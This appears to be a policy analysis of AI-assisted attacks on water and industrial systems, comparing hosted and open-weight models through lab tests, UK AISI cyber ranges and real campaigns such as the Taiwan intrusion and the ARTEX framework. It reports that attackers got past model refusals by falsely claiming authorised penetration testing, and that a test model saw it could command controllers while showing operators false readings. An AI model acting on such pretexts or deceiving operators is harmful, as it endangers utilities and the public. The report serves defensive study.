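The summer's attacks are a good reason to put defence ahead of restrictions on AI models. Attackers had entered American water systems in 2013 and 2023, before anyone reported AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers. Making a PLC unreachable from the internet keeps out both a person with engineering software and an AI agent, while restricting one model affects only the attackers who would have used it. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI gives attackers more speed and reach, but exposed equipment and slow repairs were problems for years before it.

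The usual reply is that defence takes too long. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo argued that attackers will keep the advantage as long as defence depends on "bureaucratic budget cycles and multiyear legislative processes". The record supports him. Senator Angus King told Congress in 2021 that the weaknesses of American water utilities were "an extremely dangerous situation". The EPA tried to impose a requirement two years later and failed, and in July 2026 intruders were still getting in through default passwords. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that they were back by December and that a prolific group had expanded its capabilities.

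Utilities can take some defensive steps without waiting for Congress, though. Staff in Minnesota quickly switched to manual operation, and a utility that knows about an exposed modem can disconnect it. It takes longer to reach the tens of thousands of small utilities that don't know they are exposed or can't afford to act, and many of them will probably stay exposed for years.

The July attacks are a poor argument for restricting models, because restrictions probably would not have kept these tools from the attackers. The Siemens scripts drew on public information, and TURNTAG was simple. A fairly modest model could probably have written either, as could a competent programmer with more time. Restricting the newest models would also do nothing about older ones that people have already downloaded. Restrictions could matter more for attacks that require an understanding of the target plant,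 which the July intruders lacked.

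## Tests of AI models against industrial control systems

The July intruders could reach controllers but seem to have understood little about the plants the controllers ran. In 2026 several groups tested whether an AI model could supply that understanding and whether it could carry out the intrusion. The best hosted models have taken over real control equipment in a laboratory and broken into simulated company networks without human help. The best open-weight models managed less and were about four to seven months behind in mid-2026.

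### Attack plans on paper

Frenos, an industrial security company, gave ten AI models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to piece together the steps towards a set objective. In 2,520 of its nearly 17,000 tests, the model had to produce a complete attack plan. That is about 250 attempts per model, if Frenos divided them evenly. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported these success rates in October:

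| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best models | About 90% |
| The best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos classed as frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Surprisingly, three frontier models did worse than one that anybody can download. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check why. The three may have refused some requests, in which case their scores reflect their makers' safeguards more than their ability. The harness, the software that guided the models, was also fairly simple, and Frenos' co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a more capable one could have given them an advantage.

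The open-weight score of 36.2% understates the risk, because an attacker can ask the model again. If the attempts were independent, five of them would yield at least one successful plan about 89% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that misunderstands a target once will probably misunderstand it again. The attacker would also have to work out which plan is good, and trying all five on a live plant could alert the staff or break something.

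A good plan is only part of an attack. Frenos supplied the target information, which a real attacker has to collect, and a small obstacle, such as a gate disconnected for maintenance, can make a plan fail. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky reviewed for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and the difference was whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. One such intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. But if attackers mostly lack knowledge of the plant, a model that plans well could supply some of it.

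Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject because utilities are more likely to buy its product if they fear attacks. CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes the product as a platform for simulated penetration testing of industrial systems. The low scores in the table make it harder to dismiss the study as marketing, but nobody can repeat the test because the study doesn't name the models.

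### Real equipment in a laboratory

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cyber defence, let frontier models attack real devices. Its isolated test network in Virginia imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that the researchers told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no manuals, code or engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives. In the final test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

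In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. That is not how long it would take to do damage, because a person had to approve any physical action. An attacker would presumably approve at once or leave the rule out. The firewalls and monitoring tools slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but few small waterworks could respond to an alert within 16 minutes.

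The models reached the control network, worked out what much of the equipment did and issued commands. One also recognised that it could command the controllers while showing the operators false readings. These are most of the steps an attacker would need to take before releasing water from a dam. But moving a robotic arm takes much less knowledge than flooding a valley or spoiling a water supply, where the attacker has to know which command would do harm, under what conditions, and how long staff would have to fail to notice it. Booz Allen's factory had no process that required this knowledge.

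One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a setting on another device blocked a remote motor start in one run, but the models often found ways around such obstacles. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, so the precautions that US agencies recommended in August would have made their task harder.

Forescout, another security company, set a harder task, to exploit a flaw in a PLC's internal software. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, noted in September that water utilities use such PLCs. Forescout's researchers already had a working attack on a similar PLC. They gave Claude this attack, a copy of the new target's software and a physical device to practise on, and asked it to adapt the attack.

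Claude succeeded, but Forescout reports that it needed a lot of help. It followed false leads and ran out of room to keep track of its work. The researchers switched to a stronger version of Claude partway through, steered it away from dead ends, pointed out where the flaw lay and helped it interpret the device's software. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Once the attack worked, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two harmless demonstrations that the PLC was running outside code. When the researchers then tried to extend the attack to gain lasting remote control of the device, Claude permanently disabled it by mistake.

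Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the initial work faster and more cheaply without AI, and without damaging the PLC. A novice could not have given Claude the guidance it needed. The test therefore offers little evidence that AI made this kind of attack easier for anyone at the time, but it does suggest that an expert who solves the hard part once could leave much of the rest to a model.

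The destroyed PLC would be a failure for a spy who wanted to stay hidden, but it might satisfy a saboteur who wanted to stop a pump. Staff would have to find a replacement device, because restoring a backup of the program would not be enough. Forescout thinks attackers still have easier ways to achieve many of these effects, and the July attacks support this view. Other models have since overtaken the two used in the test. The stronger of the two, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026.

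### Simulated attacks from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long series of steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower imitates an attack on an industrial control system and takes seven steps. Both matter to utilities because their office and control networks are often connected.

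In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 2 of 10 attempts but never completed the industrial one, which no model had yet done, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate one in 6 of 10, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May.

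AISI then built harder corporate ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Despite its name, it does not simulate a power plant. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

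The test conditions made these successes easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, luck is unlikely to explain twelve successes in a row.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has the best comparable result of any open-weight model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then, averaged step 11.

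| Simulated attack | Best hosted result | Best open-weight result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate network) | Completed in 7 of 10 attempts, as of July | Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts | No reported completion |
| Zero Energy (better-defended corporate network) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in every completed run | No reported test |

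Kimi K3's one success shows that a model anyone can download can attack a small, badly defended company network by itself, once someone gives it a way in. Its success rate is much less certain, because one success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a well-run network. It has no defenders, it includes a deliberate attack path, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A real intruder who needed several attempts might be discovered before succeeding.

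The evidence on open-weight models' ability to attack industrial systems is indirect. GLM-5.2 performed roughly as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges, and no model of Opus 4.5's generation had completed Cooling Tower, so GLM-5.2 would probably have failed too. Kimi K3 is stronger, but it averaged 17 steps on the corporate range, which suggests it is unlikely to carry out industrial attacks reliably.

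### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures the lag by finding an earlier hosted model that scores about the same as an open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used the ranges and 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

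The larger figure is probably more relevant to attacks on utilities, since an intrusion requires a model to keep working through many steps. But it rests on less evidence, because AISI has only a few ranges. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security reported that the research group METR has found that AI's software engineering ability doubles roughly every 4.2 months, and that AISI's cyber estimates are consistent with this. At that pace, a model 4 to 7 months behind the leaders would have about a third to a half of their ability on METR's measure.

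Other measurements give different impressions of the gap:

- Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3 did so in July. That is a lag of only about three months, but Kimi K3 succeeded far less often.
- In the July assessment by CAISI, the most capable models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 out of 41 software exploitation tasks. Kimi K3 did not manage it once.
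- In an index that Booz Allen built from attacks on a test network, Mythos scored 80 and Kimi K3 scored 38, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. But the hosted models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 46 and 36, so Kimi K3 was close to one and slightly ahead of the other.

Open-weight models therefore seem to be slightly behind ordinary hosted models and much further behind the best one. American and Chinese models have both improved steadily since early 2025, but the Chinese ones are still behind, according to a CAISI analysis described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is the best general estimate of the gap for mid-2026, but it may be too short for the hardest tasks.

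### What the lag means for utilities

If developers keep releasing weights and the lag holds, open-weight models will be able to do what today's best hosted models can do in about half a year. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so by this estimate an open-weight model of similar ability would have arrived between August and November. An open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would arrive between April and July 2027, counting from AISI's December report.

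These dates are rough. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and Kimi K3 had not done so by July. The lag could grow again if the newest methods are harder to copy, but it has been shrinking, and a utility would be unwise to assume that it will grow.

The lag is based on what models can do with their safeguards off. An attacker who uses a hosted model in the ordinary way faces refusals and may lose the account, whereas AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. A weaker downloaded model may already be more useful to someone who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards. The odd results in the Frenos study would fit this if refusals explain them.

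Price narrows the gap further. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones were 10%, 22 attempts would give it about a 90% chance of completing the attack at least once.

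Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW made a similar argument in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026). He said cheaper models can now "leapfrog the big frontier model" when their users give them more time, whereas half a year earlier an open-source model would get lost on a long task. Giving a model more time works best against unmonitored targets, which include many small waterworks.

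AISI presents the lag as time for defenders to use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable models without safeguards. A utility can disconnect exposed PLCs and change default passwords in half a year, but replacing ageing control equipment, or getting Congress to pay for better security at every small waterworks, would take far longer.

Developers could also stop releasing their strongest weights, so that new abilities in hosted models would no longer reach downloadable ones on this schedule. The models already released would remain, and they can become more dangerous without any change to their weights. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 models in Booz Allen's index, but The Next Web reported that the ranking meant little once the researchers paired the model with cheap attack software. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that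 testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Sonnet 5 is a hosted model, but people can add better software to an open-weight model in the same way, long after its release.

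## Attacks run on hosted models and attacks run on downloaded ones

Whether attackers can be cut off from a model depends on whose computers run it. Anthropic was able to close the accounts behind an espionage campaign in 2025 because it hosted the model the attackers used. Nobody can do that when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines. But most of the real attacks that investigators have tied to a named model used a hosted one, and the best-documented attack software built on downloaded weights comes from university laboratories.

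### Claude as a hosted attack tool

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers stole data, but the report describes no interference with industrial equipment.

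The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each intrusion into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators were approvers on the scale of user roles described earlier. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. In another, Claude searched a database for 2 to 6 hours, and a person took 5 to 20 minutes to decide what to steal.

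The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate based on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. It may overstate Claude's share, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, not work they do elsewhere, such as building the framework. People also made the most important decisions in the minutes they spent on the operation. Claude made mistakes that the operators had to catch, such as reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. Lawfare described the operation as "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful".

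Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. The bans took Claude away from the attackers but left them with their framework, which kept track of the campaign and sent Claude its tasks. They could presumably have connected it to another model. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' systems to other teams for longer-term use. Even after the bans, the victims had to change stolen passwords and remove back doors themselves, so Anthropic's warnings to them may have mattered as much as the bans.

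Bans can also come late. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) recounts how an earlier attacker used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic stopped the attacker only after much of the harm had happened, and SmarterArticles concludes that the industry's safeguards are fundamentally reactive. That describes this case fairly, but a late ban can still protect the next victim, and a hosting company's records can show who the earlier victims were so that someone can warn them. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, no company would have had such records.

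### An open-weight model on another company's servers

LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team described in July 2025, used an open-weight model without downloading it. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence. LameHug arrived by e-mail and sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face's online service. The model returned commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents, and the malware ran them.

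Anyone could download Qwen2.5-Coder, but LameHug accessed it through Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face could cancel the malware's access keys, and a government office could block its own computers from contacting the service. Either step would have stopped the malware on an infected computer from getting new commands. Neither would have affected the weights, so the attackers could have sent out a new version with fresh keys or one that contacted their own server. Revoking access works about as well against existing LameHug infections as closing a Claude account would if the malware used Claude, but the attackers can recover more easily because they can keep using the same model.

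In return for this dependence, attackers can have a model write new tools for each attack, which can help them avoid detection because security products often look for known tools. Trend Micro observed this advantage in two groups that used AI agents against government and financial organisations in Latin America. But an ordinary office computer can't run a large model, so malware on it has to send its requests to a model running elsewhere, and defenders can look for that traffic. On a control network with no route to the internet, malware like LameHug couldn't reach its model.

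### Models on the attacker's or victim's own machine

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment). PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released weeks earlier. It sent requests to the model through a program for running models on one's own computers, so no AI company could see or refuse them. An attacker could run the model on their own server and have infected machines connect to it.

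PromptLock turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering to study whether language models could carry out a ransomware attack. They had uploaded a sample to a public malware-scanning site during testing. PromptLock is evidence that the design is feasible, but not that criminals have used downloaded weights.

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks used. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm built at the University of Toronto that uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine. They withheld the details that would help someone rebuild it, including the model's name. They say only that the model came out in 2025, that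 they did not fine-tune it, and that it fits on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

The worm is designed to run on its victims' computing power. When it captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it can install a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that machine and switch to another if it becomes unavailable. The attacker therefore doesn't need to keep a server running or use an account that a company could close.

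The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each run lasted seven days without human direction. These were the average results:

| Stage | Machines reached, out of 33 | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a real weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
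| Installed a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm's individual attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded 44% of the time. When it failed, it had usually chosen a sensible attack but written faulty code. It spread anyway because other copies kept trying. Someone with a cheap open-weight model could do the same by hand. The worm also read published information about flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model was trained, and used it to take full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with those flaws. An old open-weight model can therefore still be dangerous to a utility that is slow to install new fixes.

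The test network was much easier to attack than a well-run one. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active defence. The researchers also built special tools to help the worm copy itself. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs rather than on captured machines. In separate tests, installing the model succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers therefore showed that each part of the self-supporting design could work, but the 62% figure doesn't come from a worm running entirely on stolen computing power.

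The Toronto experiment is stronger evidence that malware can adapt by itself than that it can work covertly, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The Toronto researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide.

Guan and colleagues stress that the worm has no single point of control. If defenders clean some machines, copies on others can keep running and reinfect them. The worm could continue even after its maker is no longer involved. But the owners of a network can still divide it into separate parts, cancel stolen passwords, isolate infected machines and fix the flaws. They can also delete the copies of the model on their own machines, but not copies elsewhere.

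Separating a utility's control network can also cut the worm off from the language model it needs to plan its next step. A PLC can't run a language model, and a small waterworks is unlikely to own a data-centre GPU, so a copy of the worm there would need a connection to a captured machine elsewhere. The worm also has to use a fairly small model. In a social media post that Johnson quotes, Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that the most capable hosted models need machines that essentially exist only in data centres.

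### The July 2026 campaign in Taiwan

The Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files that attackers had left behind after a four-day operation in early July 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the files recorded 12 waves of attacks with up to eight sub-agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

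Dream did not name the government, but the Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese. Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Dream, which sells cyber defence to governments, refused to share its data with Blanchard and Satter, so most of the details rely on the company's own account.

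#### Which model the attackers used

The attackers used two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. The press accounts don't name the models. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says the models were open-source, while Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, calls them "public AI models", which could include hosted ones. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* mentions eight open-source models, but this is probably a mistaken reference to the eight sub-agents.

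The models at first refused some steps, and the operators reportedly got round this by claiming the work was an authorised security test. Some users of Claude had done the same in 2025. People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals, so the use of a false explanation might suggest that the models were hosted. But lying to a model is easier than fine-tuning it, and attackers with a downloaded model might have tried that first.

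The reports also don't say whose computers ran the model. If a hosting company ran it, the company could have closed the attackers' accounts, but the operation would have ended before an investigation as long as Anthropic's was finished. If the attackers ran the model themselves, only the targets could have stopped them. The ministry's institute began issuing warnings on 20 July, apparently after the recorded attacks had ended.

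#### What people still did

Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes this was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Dream called it "near-autonomous", and the ministry described a mixture of manual operations and AI agents. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that a capable person still had to choose the victim and set an objective. Someone also had to build the system, which Dream said took careful adjustment and much more work than simply running a model.

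Within those limits, the agents seem to have had more freedom than Claude had in 2025. They changed tactics when blocked and searched published research for new methods. They also checked their own findings and threw out seven false ones, including a supposed database flaw that was really an e-mail server timing out. In the 2025 campaign, people had to do much of this checking and approve each major step. The ministry mentioned manual operations, but it is unclear how often people stepped in this time.

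It is also unclear who decided to go beyond the government. Dream writes that "the attacker" expanded the operation to technology suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, while SecureWorld writes that the system moved on to them. If the agents chose the energy companies themselves, they made the kind of decision that Claude's operators had kept for themselves.

#### Whether they touched a control system

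None of these accounts reports that the agents reached an industrial control system. CyberScoop quotes Dream as saying the attackers were "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses and exposed administrator pages. A scan may find no way in, so Lagonsin's statement that the operation "moved into" the nuclear agency and energy companies goes further than the quoted evidence. A nuclear safety agency also regulates power stations rather than running them, and an energy company's exposed page may belong to an office system or a website.

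In the dam scenario's terms, the agents were still looking for a way into the energy companies' systems. They did much better against the government, where they exploited predictable passwords and interfaces that lacked basic checks. Of the 85 accounts they cracked, 84 also gave access to internal systems without a second login step. Requiring one would have blocked that route, whichever model the attackers used. An outside expert quoted by TechRadar noted that Dream's report includes no previously unknown software flaw.

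### How often attackers use open weights

The public cases are too few and too unevenly reported to give a rate. Six real attacks or preparations for attack show the problem:

| Case | Model | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Claude | Hosted service |
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | Claude | Hosted service |
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight | Hugging Face's service |
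| Water utility in Monterrey, January 2026 | Claude | Hosted service |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Unnamed, reportedly open-source | Not reported |
| Scripts for Siemens PLCs, August 2026 | Unnamed | Not reported |

Three of the six cases involved Claude, and only LameHug involved a named open-weight model. None of the six is a confirmed case of attackers running downloaded weights on their own machines.

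Attacks run on downloaded models may be more common than the published cases suggest, because misuse of hosted models is much easier to catch. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse and publish what it finds. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Nobody keeps comparable records for a downloaded model. Investigators may learn that attackers used one only if they seize a computer or, as Dream did, find files left in the open.

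Open-weight models may therefore play a larger part than the named cases indicate. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, worries more about models already on the market than about the newest ones, according to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线* (2026), a Chinese report on that summer's security conferences. He said many of the flaws these models find are in how a system is configured, so attackers don't need its source code. This is a judgement about what the models can do, though, not a count of attacks.

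Stricter enforcement by hosting companies could push more attackers to open-weight models. Someone who loses several hosted accounts has a reason to download a weaker model that nobody can take away, and the loss in capability is limited because open-weight models trail hosted ones by a few months. A hosting company that then saw less misuse in its records couldn't tell whether the attackers had given up or moved to their own machines.

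## ARTEX, an attack tool that was withdrawn and kept spreading

ARTEX is an agentic offensive framework that attackers had been using for about two months when its author withdrew it in October 2026. The models it works with stayed available. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, the attackers lost their model but kept their framework when Anthropic banned their accounts. Seven weeks after ARTEX was withdrawn, it was running on far more servers than before. The withdrawal clearly failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, but it is much harder to tell whether it slowed the spread.

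### A framework without a model

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in late July 2026. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which security staff, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses. Autumn-27 had already written ScopeSentry, a program that finds an organisation's internet-facing systems and scans them for flaws. ARTEX adds AI agents to that kind of scanning, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.

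An ARTEX user connects a model and states a goal in ordinary language, and the tool's agents plan and carry out the steps. The FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that work with ARTEX. On installations that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These were capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI saw no sign of safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing.

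In most earlier cases where the model was named, it was Claude, so this is a change. But it doesn't show how often attackers run downloaded weights. DeepSeek offers an online service as well as open weights, and the alert's phrase "external LLM providers" suggests that many attackers used hosted services.

### Three campaigns

Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release. On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described thefts of data from South Korean financial institutions. The attackers, apparently motivated by money, got into a loan-inquiry service at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another. They mainly used a DeepSeek model, along with Claude Code and Grok. The FBI estimates that they took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Investigators know this partly because the attackers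 left folders of prompts and session histories open on the internet.

Two weeks later, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state, for an attack on ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. The group took over the identities that ConnectWise's applications use to enter customers' cloud systems. Kapko (2026) reported in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of these systems, at 2,900 attempts per minute.

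Ordinary scripts can also guess passwords thousands of times a minute, so the speed of the whole intrusion is a better measure of what the agents added than the sign-in rate. In several cases, the group went from first targeting an organisation to privileged cloud access in under three hours. Getting that far takes a series of different steps, each of which depends on the result of the last. Microsoft also acknowledged in its report that most of the targeting failed (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

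The third campaign was the widest. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German summary. Most were foreign ministries and other government bodies, but some were nuclear and telecommunications companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of the targeted organisations.

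The nine organisations were less than 5% of those targeted. The 2025 campaign had about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins, so Vapor Panda seems to have gained mostly the ability to attack more targets. CrowdStrike thinks the group adopted ARTEX to break into more organisations faster, and that its mission had not changed.

People chose the targets and oversaw the runs in every campaign documented so far, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that one human operator directed a hierarchy of agents in the Vapor Panda case, and that the agents' planning alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a single intrusion.

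The attackers in all three cases were after data and access to accounts. Published reports don't describe them reaching pumps, gates or turbines. The ConnectWise case is still relevant to utilities because small waterworks often depend on outside contractors for their computers, and an attacker who breaks into one supplier may gain access to many customers.

### The American warnings

In a November alert, the FBI traced misuse of ARTEX to at least August and listed energy among the affected industries. It warned that people with little technical skill could now attack many organisations at once. The agents generate a lot of network activity, which may set off alarms, but defenders have little time to respond.

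CISA followed on 30 November with the notice on agentic offensive frameworks, which names Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as well as ARTEX. The number of incidents behind the phrase "numerous incidents" is unknown. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The Hacker News pointed out that the notice also doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins.

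On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) widened the warning from ARTEX to all such tools. (A Trump administration executive order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The FBI named no victims or culprits. It advised organisations to have their systems automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the response afterwards. Automatic responses are sensible on an office network, where people may be too slow to stop a three-hour intrusion, but they are riskier on a control network.

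### What happened when the author withdrew it

Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its South Korean findings. In a statement, the developer denied any connection with the attacks, called them "entirely counter to my original intent", and said ARTEX would become closed-source and receive no further updates (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*).

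By then the code had been public for about ten weeks. GitHub users can copy a public project, and these copies, called forks, remain if the original is deleted. On the day of the removal, someone posted an English translation on GitHub. By 24 November, users had forked the translation more than 6,900 times and given it nearly 18,500 stars (bookmarks that roughly indicate interest), according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The original had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its ten weeks.

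Several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. Cox asked them about requests to take it down, and one answer became the headline of his newsletter, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026). The FBI also mentions archived copies and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO.

GitHub could have removed the translation and its forks, but the translation was still there on 24 November. The case therefore tests only what happens when an author withdraws a tool alone. If the platform had searched for copies and deleted them, ARTEX would at least have been harder for casual users to find.

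The Vapor Panda campaign shows how little the withdrawal achieved against a determined group. It began on 17 October, nine days after the code came down. The group may have downloaded ARTEX earlier or used a fork, and either way the author could not disable its copy.

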